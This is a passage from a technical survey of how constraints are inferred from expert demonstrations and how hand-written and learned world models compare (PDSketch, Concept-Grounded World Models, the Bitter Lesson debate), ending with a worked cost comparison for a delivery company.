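Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, reduce this excess caution by combining several tasks. A robot that only makes toast may never go near the sink, but one that also washes dishes will. What it avoids in both tasks, such as breaking plates, is more likely to be forbidden. Their condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are pairs of states and actions, so 50 states with four actions each would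 take 200 policies. They therefore aim only for behaviour that is about as safe as the expert's. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead proposes choosing new starting points and goals for the expert so that each demonstration resolves as much uncertainty as possible.

If the reward is unknown too, different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which an expert may choose the second of two actions at most 75% of the time. The expert chooses somewhat randomly, and the second action is worth 2 points more than the first, so without the limit the expert would choose it about 88% of the time. With the limit, the expert chooses it 75% of the time, whether it is worth 2 points more or 20.

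Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods for inferring constraints assume a known reward, and that nobody knows the exact constraints human drivers follow. Their benchmark therefore adds artificial constraints to simulated environments and trains programs to obey them and serve as the experts. This makes errors measurable, but it doesn't show how well the methods recover the rules people really follow.

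### When the dynamics are learned too

A program has to know what else an expert could have done before it can infer a constraint from the expert's behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, find these alternatives with a learned world model. They train it on the expert's own transitions, make random changes to short stretches of the expert's actions, and predict the results. They keep the alternatives that seem to get a higher reward than the expert did. If the predictions are right and the expert is optimal, each of these must break a constraint, because an optimal expert gets the highest reward the constraints allow. A neural network then learns to classify such behaviour as forbidden and the expert's behaviour as allowed, so nobody has to record a real violation.

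In four simulated mazes, the regions it marked as forbidden had an average overlap of 0.707 with the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. ICSDICE, an earlier method that also uses recordings of possible violations, scored 0.425. Every method had to mark 15% of the map, so this test measures how well they located the constraint, but not whether they could judge its size. On five simulated robot tasks, policies trained with the new constraints spent 34.6% to 96.8% fewer steps in forbidden states than those trained with ICSDICE, but they earned less reward on three of the five.

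The method's weak point is its world model, which is trained only on what the expert did but must make predictions about things the expert avoided. Choosing alternatives with higher predicted rewards also favours those the model overestimates, just as planners favour plans that a model overrates. If the model wrongly predicts that a harmless detour saves time, the expert appears to have avoided it for a reason, and the network learns to forbid it. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence on the model among the method's limitations.

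Even with perfect data, constraint inference may not recover the rule the expert had in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under idealised conditions, it finds every state from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. Suppose a truck driver must not hit a fallen tree and can't steer around it. If the truck is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop. A careful driver is never closer than 40 metres at that speed, so the learned constraint forbids being closer.

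That constraint depends on the brakes. A truck that can stop in 20 metres would have to slow down earlier than necessary. A heavily loaded truck that needs 80 metres could be travelling at full speed 60 metres from the tree, too close to stop, without breaking the learned rule. The written rule "don't hit the tree" applies to all three trucks, and a planner can work out the braking distance for each from its world model.

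## Models that are partly specified and partly learned

A truck's braking distance depends on its speed, load and brakes. Most people could list these factors, but few could give the exact formula for a particular truck, which a program could learn from recordings of trucks braking. How much of such a model to write by hand depends on how much data each piece of prior knowledge saves.

In an early controlled comparison, *PDSketch* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2022) gave the same learning method three amounts of prior knowledge and tested the results on the same tasks.

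### Leaving blanks in a domain file

PDSketch extends PDDL with blanks, written `??`, which neural networks fill in. In the delivery domain, for example, trucks burn more fuel when loaded. Someone who knows this but doesn't know the figures could write:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :effect (fuel::assign ?t
      (??f (fuel ?t) (distance ?from ?to) (cargo ?t))))
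```

Here `fuel::assign ?t` sets the truck's new fuel level, and `??f` is a neural network that calculates it from the current fuel, the distance and the cargo. The programmer chooses these inputs, and the network learns how they determine the new fuel level. The same network is used for every truck and road, so it learns from all the recorded trips together. Anything the action doesn't mention stays the same, as in STRIPS.

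The author can also leave out an input that the network needs. Without `cargo`, the network can't learn that the road from B to C takes 5 units of fuel for an empty truck and 7 for a loaded one, however many trips the company records.

Predicates can have blanks too. In one of Mao and colleagues' examples, a network turns a picture of an object into a vector for its colour, and another network turns that vector into a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the object is to be yellow. Conditions also become numbers, because training works by small adjustments. If a condition holds to degree c, and an action would change a quantity from w to w′, the new value is

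c · w′ + (1 − c) · w.

For example, suppose putting a dry block (w = 0) into a certain kind of container makes the block fully wet (w′ = 1). If the network assigns an 80% probability to the container being of that kind, the predicted wetness is 0.8.

Each training example is a sequence of states and actions, with a goal and a label at every step for whether the goal is met. The loss adds the errors in predicting these labels to the errors in predicting the next state. The program can learn what "yellow" means from which attempts to fetch something yellow succeed, so nobody has to label the yellow objects.

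After training, A*, a standard search algorithm, plans with the model. Its heuristic comes from a simplified problem in which an object can be in several places at once, much like ignoring deletions in PDDL. The program rounds the networks' outputs to a limited set of values to calculate the heuristic. This rounding affects only the order of the search, because the networks' unrounded outputs still predict the result of each action.

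### How much data the structure replaced

The main test used BabyAI, a simple video game in which an agent moves around a 7×7 grid. Each task is to go to, pick up or open something, for example "pick up a blue key". Mao and colleagues trained all the models on grids with four doors and four objects, then tested them on similar grids and on more crowded ones with six doors and eight objects.

They wrote three versions of the PDSketch model:

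- The weakest version divides the world into objects but describes each object with a single vector. Any action can depend on everything.
- The abstract version separates an object's position from its appearance and adds a predicate called `facing`. Moving forward depends only on the robot's position and direction and on whatever it is facing. The networks still have to learn when the robot is facing an object, and which objects block it.
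- The strongest version contains the full rules for the robot's movements, and the networks learn only to recognise objects.

The table shows the share of tasks solved. Decision Transformer, like behavioural cloning, learns to predict actions from demonstrations:

| Model | 4 doors, 4 objects | 6 doors, 8 objects |
|---|---|---|
| PDSketch, weakest prior | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| PDSketch, abstract structure | 0.99 | 0.98 |
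| PDSketch, full movement rules | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DreamerV2 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Decision Transformer | 0.91 | 0.82 |

On the crowded grids, the weakest version did worse than all three rival methods, so the advantage came from the added structure and not from learning a model and planning with it alone. The comparison with DreamerV2 is harder to interpret because DreamerV2 was not given a world divided into objects and also follows a learned policy instead of searching for a plan.

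The researchers also varied the amount of training data, which gives a rough exchange rate between knowledge and experience:

| Training episodes | Weakest prior | Abstract structure | Full movement rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The abstract version did better with 1,000 episodes than the weakest version did with 10,000, so a few lines about what the robot is facing improved results more than 9,000 extra episodes did. The full movement rules helped a lot with 100 episodes but hardly at all with 1,000, because by then the abstract version had learned the same thing from data.

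Prior knowledge helped even more when the program had to collect its own data. The version with full movement rules reached 0.99 within 10,000 attempts, while the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO reportedly needed 200,000. The other two versions got stuck at about 6% because their early plans almost never reached the goal, which left them few successes to learn from.

Structure also made planning more efficient. The planner needed to examine only about a fifth as many states to solve 80% of the tasks when it used PDSketch's heuristic instead of one that a neural network had learned from demonstrations. Mao and colleagues counted states rather than measuring time, so this result doesn't show how much time the planner saved.

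In the other test, a simulated robot arm painted blocks by putting them into bowls and then arranged them in a box. With 100 demonstrations, PDSketch succeeded 91% of the time and behavioural cloning 70%. With 1,000, they succeeded 99% and 95% of the time, so extra data made up for most of the structure that behavioural cloning lacked on this task. But PDSketch could also plan for goals it had not trained on. It succeeded at least 98% of the time on two of these, including painting every block yellow, and 87% of the time on a third that involved stacking.

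Both tests were small simulations. A separate system located the objects, and people supplied the robot's basic skills. PDSketch also can't find a better way to divide up the world than the one its author chose.

### Writing all the rules and learning to see

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani et al., October 2026) goes further than the strongest version of PDSketch. In its Concept-Grounded World Models (CGWMs), people write all the rules of a game, and a neural network learns only to recognise the things named in the rules.

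One of the games has two rooms with a door between them. The agent has to step on a button to open the door, then reach a goal in the other room without touching lava. For each cell of the grid, the network estimates from the picture whether the cell contains the agent, a wall, lava, the button, the door or the goal. Hand-written rules then predict what happens next. One rule is that an agent in cell (1,2) that moves right will end up in cell (1,3) if there is no wall there.

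The training images aren't labeled with these things. Each recorded game is labeled only with whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. The network has to infer the rest from the rules. For instance, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and the cell to its right isn't the closed door, that cell must be a wall.

Training can also satisfy such a rule in a useless way. If the network never recognises an agent, it never registers one bumping into a wall, so the rule about walls is never broken. Andreoni and colleagues therefore use each rule of this kind to adjust only its conclusion (the wall), not its evidence (the agent). They also discourage the network from settling on definite answers too early.

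With both safeguards and 3,200 recorded games, the network achieved a perfect F1 score of 1.00 for recognition. The score fell to 0.25 without the first safeguard and 0.63 without the second. An earlier method, NeSy-MM, scored 0.78 with the same rules and labels. The value of the rules therefore depended heavily on how the program used them. With both safeguards, 50 games were enough for a score of 0.98.

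The goal is a formula in temporal logic, like the constraints in PDDL3. The planner gradually adjusts a sequence of actions until the rules predict that the formula will be true. Andreoni and colleagues compared this with LeWorldModel, a neural world model. They gave LeWorldModel several advantages, including a reward signal at every step, about four times as many training steps and a new picture after every five actions. CGWM planned everything from the first picture. In the second game, Ice Slider, the agent slides until something stops it:

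| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a button and a door | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two rooms with a new rule for the door | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, no more moves than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

Under the new rule, the door keeps opening and closing after the agent presses the button, and it crushes the agent if it closes while the agent is in the doorway. People rewrote the rules for CGWM, and its network needed no retraining. LeWorldModel received neither the new rules nor any recordings of the new door. Its 7.2% result therefore reflects the lack of an update and doesn't measure how hard the new door would be to learn.

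CGWM had complete and exact rules throughout, and both games were deterministic and fully visible. The results therefore show how well a program can learn perception when it already has the correct rules. They are better evidence that people can replace the rules than that they can replace the goal, because every planning test had the same goal of reaching a certain cell.

### Does built-in knowledge lose in the long run?

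Richard Sutton, co-author of the reinforcement learning textbook that describes Dyna-Q, considers this kind of work a mistake in the long run. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that building in knowledge always helps at first, but that progress then levels off. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, because these methods keep improving with more computation, and computation keeps getting cheaper. His examples include:

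- chess, where a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game
- Go, where the same thing happened 20 years later, with learning from self-play as well as search
- speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook systems that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave out ideas such as objects, space and symmetries.

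The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that the networks behind modern image recognition also contain human knowledge. People know that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so they design the networks to apply the same small filters across all of it, which is called convolution. People also choose the network's structure and prepare its training data, so in Brooks's view the human work has shifted to these tasks. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) attributes a similar argument to Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford.

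Chess and Go are weaker evidence against hand-written world models than they may seem. The winning programs were still given the rules of the game, and the knowledge they lacked was mostly advice on how to search. MuZero is better evidence for Sutton's argument, since it played just as well with a learned model.

The results with PDSketch partly fit Sutton's account. The full movement rules helped enormously with 100 episodes and hardly at all with 1,000. But the division into position, appearance and `facing` still helped with 10,000 episodes, especially on the crowded grids. Sutton could fairly answer that 10,000 episodes of a grid game is very little experience, and that his argument is about what happens over decades. The truck model without `cargo` also illustrates his warning that built-in ideas can hold a system back, because more data can't correct the model.

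Brooks's point holds for the learned systems in these comparisons. In its original form, LeWorldModel represents the whole image as one vector. After ten predicted steps in the two-room game, Andreoni and colleagues could recover almost nothing from that vector about where the agent was or whether the door was open (F1 score 0.00). The score reached 0.90 only when they built the grid into the model by giving it a separate vector for each cell.

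This doesn't show that people should also write all the rules. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution and certain invariances, so the two sides disagree mainly about how specific the built-in knowledge should be. Representing each cell as a vector works for any game on a grid, whereas a rule about a door applies to one game and has to be rewritten when the door changes. General structure, such as the cell vectors, seems safer to build in unless data are scarce or the exact rules are already known.

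Data are especially scarce in robotics. In May 2025, leading roboticists, including PDSketch co-designer Leslie Kaelbling, publicly debated whether "data will solve robotics and automation" (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). Goldberg (2025) argues in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that conventional engineering can make up for the missing data.

Brooks also expected slower progress in computer chips to make Sutton's approach impractical. That prediction looks wrong so far, because the computing power available for AI has grown greatly since 2019. His advice to count everything a solution requires, including human work, is still useful.

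### When each approach is cheapest

The delivery company could follow that advice with a simple calculation. The prices, hours and failure rates are invented, but the numbers of traces at the start are based on the PDSketch experiment, where the abstract version did well with 1,000 episodes and the weakest version needed at least 10,000.

| Model | Work at the start | Work for each change | Failed deliveries |
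|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 300 hours | 20 hours | 1% |
| Sketch with blanks | 60 hours, 1,000 traces | 6 hours, 200 traces | 3% |
| Learned | 10 hours, 10,000 traces | 1 hour, 2,000 traces | 8% |

An expert costs $100 an hour. A trace costs only 10 cents, because the trucks already record their trips. If S is the cost of the work at the start, U the cost of each change, p the share of deliveries that fail and F the cost of a failure, then k changes and N deliveries cost

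S + kU + N · p · F.

For the hand-written model, S is $30,000 and U is $2,000. For the sketch they are $6,100 and $620, and for the learned model $2,000 and $300. The best choice depends on the circumstances:

| Deliveries | Changes | Cost of a failure | Hand-written | Sketch | Learned | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | $50 | $50,500 | $13,800 | $9,000 | learned |
| 10,000 | 10 | $50 | $55,000 | $27,300 | $45,000 | sketch |
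| 100,000 | 10 | $50 | $100,000 | $162,300 | $405,000 | hand-written |
| 100,000 | 100 | $50 | $280,000 | $218,100 | $432,000 | sketch |
| 1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $162,300 | $405,000 | hand-written |

With ten changes and $50 per failure, the learned model is cheapest up to 2,920 deliveries and the sketch is cheapest from there to 37,700. Beyond that, the hand-written model is cheapest because its lower failure rate saves more than its extra labour costs. With 100 changes, these limits rise to 14,440 and 161,900, because each change takes more expert time with the hand-written model. More expensive failures favour the hand-written model, just as more deliveries do, so at $5,000 per failure it is cheapest even for 1,000 deliveries.

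The price of traces matters just as much. If the company had no records and had to pay $10 for each trace, the learned model in the first case would cost $306,000 instead of $9,000, and the sketch would be the cheapest option at $43,500.

Sutton's argument implies that these figures will keep moving in favour of learning. If the learned model failed as rarely as the hand-written one, at no extra cost, it would be the cheapest in every row of the table. But language models can also make hand-written models cheaper. Suppose a language model drafts the domain file, which cuts the experts' initial work from 300 hours to 60 and their work on each change from 20 hours to 4, while their checks keep failures at 1%. With ten changes and traces at 10 cents, the complete domain file would cost less than the sketch for any number of deliveries, unless the language model also made the sketch cheaper.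 At $50 per failure, the complete file would also cost less than the learned model from about 1,430 deliveries onward.
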